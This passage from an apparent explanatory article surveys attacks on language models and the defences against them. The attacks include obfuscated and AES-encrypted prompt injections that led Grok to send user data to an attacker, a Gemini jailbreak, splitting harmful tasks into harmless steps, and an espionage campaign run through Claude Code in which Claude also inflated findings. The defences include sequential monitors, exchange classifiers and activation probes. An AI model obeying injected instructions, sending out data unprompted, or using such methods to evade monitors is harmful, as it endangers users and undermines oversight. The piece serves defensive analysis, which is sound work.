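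This result complicates the explanation for why the attack works. The researchers argue that only a model with enough reasoning ability and a way to run programs can extract the instruction. They may be right, although they don't report trying GPT-5 without its Python tool. But GPT-4o mini only had to recognise a hint that something was hidden, as with the visible ciphers of controlled-release prompting, and didn't need to extract anything.

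However, the added sentence may not be a lasting solution. Harmless texts can contain the same kind of phrase, so the researchers expect false positives, though they did not measure them. They also say that countless other versions of the technique are possible, and an attacker could look for one with a different hint.

Monitoring the target model avoids this problem, because the model has to uncover the instruction before it can act on it. PuzzleMask always failed on Anthropic's Opus-class models. Check Point Research attributes this to a built-in classifier that ends the conversation when it detects the model working on an obfuscated prompt, and says that Claude Fable 5 later had one too. The target model does the heavy computation of solving the puzzle, so the classifier only has to detect that this is happening. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made on these models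 or how often the classifier interrupts people with harmless puzzles.

A guard as powerful as the target model might also find the instruction, but the researchers consider this too expensive for most uses. They informed Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in November and December 2025. There appears to be no published test of PuzzleMask on OpenAI's models after GPT-5.

### The web page that Grok decrypted

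Cryptographic Context Injection encrypts its instructions so that a filter cannot read them, rather than making them look like ordinary writing as PuzzleMask does. The security company Adversa AI demonstrated the encryption attack on two live services, Grok and Gemini.

In the Grok attack, the attacker encrypts instructions with AES-256, a strong standard method, and puts them on a web page with the key and directions for decrypting them. A language model can work through a substitution cipher letter by letter, but it has to run a program to decrypt AES, and Grok had a tool for running programs. The filters that check incoming text generally don't run programs, so they can't read the instructions even though the key is on the same page.

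The victim only has to ask Grok to summarise the page. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them. It collected the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and all the user's prompts in that conversation. It then opened a web address containing this information, which sent it to the attacker's server. The user saw no warning and didn't have to click anything.

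The attack Adversa describes takes prompts only from the current conversation, although the headline refers to stolen "chat histories". That can still be serious, because it would expose a question about a medical result that the user had asked earlier in the same chat.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts on Grok 4.5 Fast, and attributes the failures to decryption errors. If that explanation is right, a model that made fewer mistakes when running programs might be easier to attack.

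A 40% rate also has different consequences here than for a jailbreak, because people other than the attacker make the attempts. If 1,000 people asked Grok to summarise the page and the rate held, about 400 of them would lose their data, and the attacker would not need an account.

Adversa reported the attack to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19, the day before Adversa published it. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to a request for comment. No fix seems to have been announced since.

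Researchers had previously warned xAI about a similar leak, in which Grok followed instructions hidden in an image and sent out the user's chat messages. Three volunteers reproduced the leak on the first try, but xAI closed the report and said the problem had no practical impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*.

### The same trick as a jailbreak on Gemini

Adversa attacked Gemini 3 Flash as a user, sending a single prompt that asked it to decrypt a text by running a program. The decrypted text imitated a technical message and contained a jailbreak. Gemini wrote instructions for building an incendiary weapon, then used the program to encrypt them, so that a filter checking the final answer would receive only ciphertext. A variation of the attack made Gemini reveal the confidential instructions Google gives it.

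The jailbreak tax that weakened older cipher attacks should disappear, because the model writes in plain English and a program does the encoding without mistakes. The plain text still exists briefly inside the service, where a filter checking what the model passes to its tools could find it.

Adversa gives no success rate for Gemini but says the rate had fallen sharply by August. Adversa never reported the attack to Google because of Google's rule on jailbreaks.

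The theft of user data doesn't work on Gemini, although the jailbreak got past its filters. Rony Utevsky, Adversa's lead researcher, told The Register that the theft fails because Gemini doesn't give its Python tool access to outside websites.

### Does the model trust what it decrypts?

Adversa argues that encryption hides the instructions from a filter and also makes the model trust them more than it would trust the same words on a web page, because they appear as the output of the model's own work once it has run the program.

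This would be an important weakness, because agents constantly read the output of programs. But Adversa reports no comparison that would establish it, such as putting the same instructions on the page in plain text or having a program print them unencrypted. If Grok had obeyed the plain-text page just as often, extra trust in program output would not explain the attack's success. Adversa also does not establish whether a weaker encoding would have passed the filters.

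In either case, the theft needed a further failure. Grok could place private data in a web address and open it without asking anyone.

### When the harm is an action

A filter that looks for dangerous text has little to flag in these cases, because the same command can be harmful or legitimate depending on who gives it. Ransomware encrypts a folder and deletes the unencrypted copies, but a careful owner might want the same done before travelling with a laptop. GPT-5 showed little resistance to carrying out this command in Check Point's test. Training a model to refuse such commands would make it less useful to the laptop's owner.

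The model therefore has to work out whose instructions it is reading, as with any prompt injection. Check Point's test didn't measure how well GPT-5 does this, because the researchers sent their prompts to it directly, which gave it some reason to treat the hidden instruction as the user's own. An agent that found the same passage on a web page might ignore it more often. If a user copies the passage from the web and pastes it into a chat, it arrives as part of the user's message. Check Point Research advises as much caution with such text as with downloaded programs.

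Attackers are already trying to profit from agents that can act. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The model's written answer to the victim may be harmless even when the agent makes the payment.

An output filter can hold back a harmful answer while checking it, but it can't recall data that has already reached an attacker's server, so the check has to come before the action. Adversa AI recommends that agents ask for confirmation before contacting a new website and show the actual data they are about to send. If nobody is there to confirm, the system should block the request. These measures would probably have exposed the Grok theft, but an agent that browses widely would have to ask often, and people may start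 to approve requests without reading them.

Adversa also recommends reading untrusted pages in a separate context that has no tools or passwords and returns only structured data to the main agent. This resembles paraphrasing, and it suits web pages better than a user's own messages, since someone who wants a summary of a page doesn't need its exact wording. It should also stop encrypted instructions, unless the separate context copies the ciphertext into its results. The copy would have to be exact, because with the type of AES that Adversa used, changing a single character makes decryption fail.

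Adversa advises against automatically blocking every page that combines unreadable data with directions for decrypting it, and would only flag such pages for review. It prefers to watch for suspicious sequences of actions, such as an agent reading an unknown page, running a program and then contacting an unfamiliar server. Adversa sells a product that does this, and says the product stopped the Grok attack when the company recreated it on a coding agent. Adversa doesn't say how often the product interrupts legitimate work.

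Users can do less to protect themselves. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) suggests removing permissions that an assistant doesn't need and keeping passwords and sensitive health details out of chats, which would limit the damage. It also advises users to be suspicious when an assistant asks to decrypt something or open a new link, but this would not have helped in Adversa's demonstration because Grok made no such request.

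Watching sequences may become more important if attackers split an instruction among several encrypted fragments or web pages, each meaningless alone, and have the agent's own program join them. Utevsky told The Register that attackers could do this, but Adversa has not demonstrated it.

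## Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer systems. The operators split the work into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. The espionage campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

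### How the campaign worked

The operators chose the targets and built a program that divided the work among several copies of Claude, kept track of the attack and collected the results. Each copy could therefore do its part without knowing the overall plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

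The operators can't have relied on splitting alone. Claude also created a secret account in a victim's database and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services, and such tasks are hard to pass off as harmless even when small. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing, in which a company has specialists attack its own systems. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part. The false identity gave Claude a reason to do tasks that splitting couldn't disguise, and splitting probably kept Claude from seeing much that would have contradicted the story. Anthropic doesn't report how Claude responded to the same tasks without the false identity, so the campaign doesn't show how well splitting works alone.

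Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Anthropic doesn't describe the exact signal, but the traffic was unusual, with thousands of requests at peak times and several operations per second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the organisations affected. Monitoring stopped the campaign only after Claude had carried out many of the tasks and some break-ins had succeeded.

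Outsiders can check little of this account. Anthropic doesn't name the victims or list technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other companies look for the same group. It bases its estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work on the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't show the calculation. The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of that work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends that security teams use AI for defence and sells a model they could use.

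### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic published server addresses and domain names for several of the groups behind them.

An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build spying software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator divided the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided work.

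A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

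In another case, a purchasing manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods in spite of European export controls. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers were, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around the controls. A filter could have caught the briefings without linking them to the other requests, so the case is partly a failure to notice plain evidence.

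Individual conversations may not reveal a harm even when no one has split a task into steps. A Chinese app company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play because the deception was in what the company had told its users.

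Anthropic selected these cases from the operations it had caught because they were notable. They show that attackers split tasks in practice, but not how often they do it or how often they go undetected. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from others in how they orchestrate the work, and no longer in their technical skill.

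### When there is nothing to refuse

An attacker who splits a harmful task into steps may never send the model a request that it ought to refuse, whereas Deceptive Delight and controlled-release prompting both involve such a request. For example, someone might ask for a login page, a polite email about resetting a password and instructions for putting a website online. A model can properly answer all three, and most people who ask for these things have good reasons. The harm arises when one person combines the answers into a phishing kit, a set of tools for tricking people into giving away their passwords. More safety training would not solve the problem, because a model that refused these requests would have to refuse them for everyone.

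This also distinguishes splitting from attacks that have the model reassemble fragments within a single prompt, where the model eventually receives the harmful request.

Research on splitting goes back to two studies from 2024. Glukhov and colleagues, in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, examined how individually safe answers can leak unsafe information. Jones and colleagues, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, used a weak model without safeguards alongside a strong model that has them. The weak model divides the harmful task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them without ever receiving the task itself, and the weak model combines the answers. The weak model doesn't need to be able to answer the questions on its own.

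People may also split a harmful project into harmless questions without meaning to deceive. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT questions such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, treat this as an example of splitting, but he may just have been asking about things he didn't know. The difference hardly matters for monitoring, since the messages look the same either way.

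### How much splitting helps an attacker

A fair test of splitting needs tasks that a strong model refuses and a weak model can't do, because otherwise the attacker could give the whole task to one of them. Brown and colleagues built such a test from an existing set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions to be more harmful, which gave 4,800 candidates. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused it, and two weaker models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity.

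They then used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to divide each biology question and combine the answers. Each attack could call the target model at most 12 times per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly with the researchers' improved version of splitting and with the best of four jailbreaks. All the target models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
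|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting was clearly the best method on o3 and GPT-5. On Claude and GPT-4o it did about as well as the best jailbreak, and it did worse on Gemini, which answered most of the questions anyway. GPT-5 was much harder to jailbreak than the older models, but that improvement gave less protection against splitting.

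The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% makes the attack look stronger than it is, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If the questions kept the original set's four options, random guessing would score 25%, so an attacker would gain about 26 percentage points over it. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out a dangerous project, which requires many correct answers in a row.

Splitting also didn't remove refusals altogether. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Many of the pieces evidently still looked harmful, or the weak model divided the questions badly. On questions the target model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, a drawback similar to the jailbreak tax. The attacker loses information whenever the pieces don't quite cover the original question.

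*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (June 2025) introduced DecomposedHarm, the largest collection of split tasks. It contains 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version divided into harmless-looking steps. The attack succeeded 87% of the time on average on GPT-4o, though the model also answered 42% of the harmful biology questions without splitting.

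Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that many existing harmful tasks don't divide naturally into steps, which can distort the results. They built their own collection, DecompBench, by writing 101 templates for attacks such as falsifying audit records or stealing data, each a chain of dependent steps. They filled in the templates with actions an agent can take in a simulated company's databases, code storage and messaging system. This produced 253 tasks, which GPT-4o then divided into three to nine steps each, with an average of six.

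Three guard models classified about 97% of the steps as harmless when given each step alone. Leading agents often refused the whole tasks but rarely refused the steps. However, some steps looked harmless only because they referred to a file where an earlier step had stored the suspicious details, and a guard that opened the file might have classified them differently. DecompBench therefore tests together whether guards keep track of earlier steps and whether they read what the agent reads.

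Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, offer the best evidence on newer models. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two projects: a phishing kit and a petrol bomb. An expert divided each project into steps. The researchers then sent the steps in one message, in successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions where each new agent received only the earlier results it needed. They ran every combination 20 times, for 1,080 runs.

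The average success rate was 18.7% when the steps were sent in one message, 26% over several turns and 37.4% over separate sessions. The steps were the same in all three cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of separating them. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which fits the explanation that models in the other cases were recognising the combined purpose.

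The averages hide large differences between models. Separate sessions had no meaningful effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. An attempt counted as a success if a model judge found at least half of the required components, so a "successful" phishing kit might have been unfinished. The researchers tested only two projects, and a third could have changed the averages a lot.

### A monitor that rereads the conversation

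The obvious defence against splitting within a conversation is to judge the steps together. Each time a new request arrives, a sequential monitor rereads all the requests so far and checks whether they are harmful together. Suppose a user asks an agent, one request at a time, to copy a customer database, compress the copy, send it to a private address and delete the record of the transfer. The first two requests could be a routine backup, but the third is suspicious. The fourth would look like routine log cleanup to a filter that read it alone, but after the other three it makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

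Rereading the conversation at each step takes more computing as it grows. For a task with seven steps of equal length, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 steps' worth of text, four times as much as a filter that reads each step once. For 100 steps it reads 5,050 steps' worth, about 50 times as much. The monitor therefore has to run on little computing power.

DecomposedHarm used a small language model with carefully written instructions as a monitor. The monitor achieved a 93% defence success rate, better than Llama Guard 4 or the reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by half. The paper calls the defence "surprisingly easy". The result suggests that recognising a split task takes less reasoning ability than one might expect, if the monitor sees all the pieces.

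An attacker could try to bury the harmful steps among unrelated ones, the same dilution that bundling relies on. The team reports that its monitors remained robust when it mixed in many random tasks and also used an automated search for better attacks. This makes sense for a monitor that looks for steps that belong together, because an unrelated request for a soup recipe doesn't make the copied database less suspicious. However, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the same study as showing that random harmless tasks make split attacks harder to recognise. The two descriptions are compatible if the monitors lost some accuracy but still caught most attacks.

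### When to raise the alarm

The 93% figure includes any alarm raised up to the step that makes the harm possible, so a monitor could score well by stopping people very early, on little evidence. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured timing, using a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. Alarms outside this window are either too early or too late.

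In one example, an agent drafts an email meant to trick people into giving up their passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that had shown no sign of harm, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

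The benchmark contains about 6,200 agent transcripts, including split attacks, prompt injections and harmless tasks. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups and let each wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. The table shows four set-ups that used Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor. The two columns for split attacks may use different alarm thresholds, since the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure.

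| What the monitor does | Split attacks flagged | Split attacks flagged inside the window | Prompt injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| Rereads everything and judges the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold |
| Rereads everything and judges the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
| Picks out suspicious passages and scores them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

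Rereading the conversation greatly improved detection but not timing. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm inside the window in only half of the split attacks, and nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early. The monitor that judged the tasks together also failed on prompt injections, where its false positive rate never fell below 63%. Judging the agent's latest action worked on both kinds of attack.

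An early alarm may not be a mistake. If the user is preparing an attack, the best outcome is to stop the agent before it does anything harmful. When the monitor that judged the tasks together raised an alarm early, it most often did so one message before the window, after the user had made the request but before the agent had agreed to it. Counting alarms up to four messages early as on time raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

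The stronger argument against early alarms is that people with legitimate projects often start the same way. Most of the early alarms that Pramod and colleagues examined came at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. For example, a company that tests its own staff with fake phishing emails also has to write them. How early an alarm should come therefore depends on what it triggers. An early alarm does little harm if it only leads the service to ask a question or run a slower check, but the service needs better evidence before it ends the task or closes the account.

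Monitors also flag cases where the agent refuses and no harm happens. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such flags might be useful to some services, since a refused request is still a sign of what the user intends. But they don't help stop harmful actions, because the agent has already refused.

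These results come from simulations in which one Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and invented the output of their tools. Language models also marked where each window opened in the split attacks, and two of them agreed on the exact message in 67.5% of the 40 transcripts that both marked. The share of alarms inside the window is therefore approximate, but labelling errors alone can't explain the large gap between detecting an attack and timing the alarm correctly.

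### Remembering earlier sessions

A sequential monitor can only review the steps it has stored. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each step, the monitor has no earlier steps to review. The defender then has to keep records across conversations and decide what to include in them.

Keeping only a user's most recent requests is simple, but an attacker can easily defeat it by sending harmless messages until the harmful ones drop out. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, regardless of age, and had a model judge them together. They scored detectors by the probability of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 when it judged single requests to 0.86 when it judged each user's collected requests together. The harmless requests in this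 test also covered hazardous biology and similar topics, which made them much harder to tell from harmful ones than ordinary traffic would be. Mixing in many harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably.

This method is weak because it has to recognise a suspicious request when it arrives, and a well-divided task may contain no request that makes the top 30. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching the stored requests each time a new one comes in, to find any that serve the same underlying aim, even if they are about different subjects. A classifier then judges them together. An old request for a login page could become relevant months later, when the same user asks for an email about resetting a password. The researchers don't regard the search as a complete defence by itself.

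Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, tracks what a user has obtained rather than what they requested. It uses an expert-written list of components for each kind of attack. A phishing kit, for example, might require a fake login page, code for sending email, a persuasive message and a disguised link. After every session, Magnet marks the components that the answers or the agent's actions supplied. Once a user has collected a chosen fraction of the list, it flags the account and can list the components it found.

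This design makes dilution useless, because harmless sessions neither add to the list nor remove anything from it. A false story about the user's purpose doesn't help either, since the detector checks only the results. But the detector can catch only attacks that an expert has thought to describe. If components never expire, the list also becomes less informative over time. Suppose an attack has four components, and each of a web designer's sessions has a 2% chance of supplying any given one for innocent reasons. If these chances are independent, the designer has a 57% chance of completing the list within 100 sessions. Letting old components expire would reduce this problem, but a patient attacker could then wait for earlier components to expire before supplying the rest.

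Monitors that check one account at a time miss misuse that an attacker spreads across many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) proposes grouping similar requests from all users as they arrive. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspicion. When a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one operation. This second check is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

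In simulated traffic, the method caught attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. At 100 to one, the method caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%. A real service would have a far smaller share of harmful traffic, which would probably reduce the advantage further.

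Six testers tried to get past the monitor over two months. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variations of the same attack even when they change accounts. But Brown and colleagues say the monitor does not solve the problem. It depends on the pieces of an attack resembling one another, and a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

### Legitimate work and privacy

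Combining a user's requests helps a monitor only if together they reveal what the user intends, and in some fields they don't. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for designing new molecules from them. The researcher's stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same tools could produce paralysing toxins. Even someone who read the entire project couldn't be sure which use the researcher intended. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it focuses on known weapons and on people without expertise.

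Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm. It wants to offer its models' strongest biology abilities only to approved users, and to judge requests partly by who is asking and where they work. This could reduce false positives for scientists at well-known institutions, but it would probably increase them for students, independent researchers and people in countries the company doesn't serve. Identity checks also have to be reliable, because the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign succeeded partly by claiming to be security professionals.

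Better memory also means more surveillance, because a company can connect a request in March with another in September only if it keeps some record of both. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and every method that works across sessions extends that surveillance. People ask chat services about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work, and a system that searches for hidden connections between their questions will sometimes find connections that aren't there. Keeping only a list of components, as Magnet could, would reveal less than keeping the messages, but a wrongly flagged user might then have trouble proving that a request had an innocent purpose, such as making a login page for a bakery.

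Some customers pay for services that store none of their messages, often for good reasons such as patient confidentiality, but attackers can use these services too. Anthropic found a platform that used one to hide content while giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. Some of the scientists worked with military institutions, and one project aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

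The platform also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, so no single company could see the whole project, even if it kept track of every request it received. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI companies and with government authorities, which allows them to investigate but doesn't let anyone see all the requests as they are made. That would require access to people's conversations with several companies' models at once.

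## Filters that read the prompt and the answer together

A filter has to connect messages to catch a task that an attacker has split across them. If the attacker hides the whole task in one message, the prompt and the answer together usually contain all the evidence, but a service that checks them separately can still miss it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025, had this weakness because one classifier read the prompt and another read the answer without the prompt. The filters are named after a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content that a language model uses to generate training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers got past this pair and how Anthropic replaced it. The models they protected all date from 2025.

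### Scattered requests and disguised answers

Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as a computer program, and asking the model to reassemble them.

Attackers had the model disguise its answer to get past the output classifier. Suppose the organiser of Nora's surprise party writes "From now on, call the party the dentist", and a friend replies "The dentist is at seven on Saturday". Nora would understand the reply only if she had also read the organiser's message. In the same way, attackers had a model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. Other disguises, such as standard computer encodings, don't depend on the prompt, so a filter with the right training could read them from the answer alone.

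These disguises make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, using two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first attack and 49% with the second. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model's margin over guessing therefore fell from 49 percentage points to 7 with the first attack and 24 with the second.

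A jailbreak tax of that size would ruin many long projects. But one attack reduced the model's performance far less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce it even less. Rivasseau's tests of cipher attacks suggest that newer models are also better at writing in cipher.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Anthropic replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt before the target model answers. As the model writes the answer, the classifier checks each small batch of text together with the prompt and everything written so far. If it flags a batch, the answer stops there.

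Reading the prompt and the answer together helps with disguised answers because the prompt usually explains the disguise. It also helps with scattered requests because, when answering, the model often writes out the reassembled request in a form that resembles a cipher, and Anthropic had already trained its prompt classifiers to block ciphers.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took a prompt classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well. They don't report whether it sometimes ignored the answer and judged only the prompt. The HaloGuard team had to train its own filter not to do this.

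The main drawback was that checking every answer with Haiku made the whole system about 50% more expensive to run, because the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku.

### A cheap check before the expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, better classifier. Both read the prompt and the answer. The larger classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was about a third its size.

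A false alarm at the first stage uses only a little extra computing, because the second stage decides whether to block the message. The first stage can therefore flag messages far more readily than a filter that blocks them itself. The researchers set it to flag nearly all the attacks in their internal test data, which meant sending about 10% of ordinary traffic to the second stage.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. Even on its own, the improved second-stage classifier would have used three times less. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to process everything.

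### A probe on the model's own activations

The final system replaces the first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers called activations. The target model has to compute these anyway. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score *z*, which it converts into a probability of harm:

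*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Training sets the probe's weights so that harmful exchanges get high scores. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe gives a new score after every token, and a single high score could stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it. If 15 tokens score −2 and the next scores 8, the score of 8 alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm. The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. If all 16 tokens scored 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88%. A run of suspicious tokens can therefore raise the probability more than an isolated spike. The running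 system instead smooths the scores with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

An attacker might try to dilute the average score by having the model put harmless characters between the harmful words. Adding a harmless paragraph elsewhere in the answer wouldn't help, because the average covers only a short stretch of text. Even a harmless character in the middle of a dangerous instruction may get a high score, because each token's activations also reflect the text before it.

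A second change to the training deals with harmful answers that start harmlessly. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer before the model has finished it. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would label the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's estimate for it towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score. A token that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The harmless opening therefore has almost no influence on the training, while a high-scoring false alarm in a harmless answer has a lot.

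On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacks by people paid to find weaknesses), the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

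In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier, which scores those exchanges. The decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's.

### What the testers found

Anthropic offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all eight of its test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced useful answers to at least six of the eight. An answer was useful if language models judged that it contained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

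| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

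The exchange classifier had less than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old system. But if the two were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The final system's lead over the cascade is even less certain, since a lead that large would appear by chance about half the time.

Counting the three newer systems together strengthens the case for reading the whole exchange. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and luck would produce such a difference from the old system less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the tests were otherwise identical, but the systems protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters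 little because the classifiers provide most of the protection.

The number of vulnerabilities per query also depends on how the testers work. Someone who sends 10,000 small variations of a failed attack makes the system look safer than someone who thinks for a day and sends ten queries, so it is useful to count hours as well. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The old system had four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each, and the exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. Thirty hours is not much for a group that seriously wants a weapon, although the attack found in that time did not work on all eight questions.

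None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the cascade either, but experts outside the reward programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. That paid testers found none for the final system is therefore only limited evidence that none exists. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI testing bodies and FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system, but don't say who broke the cascade or whether the same people tried its successor.

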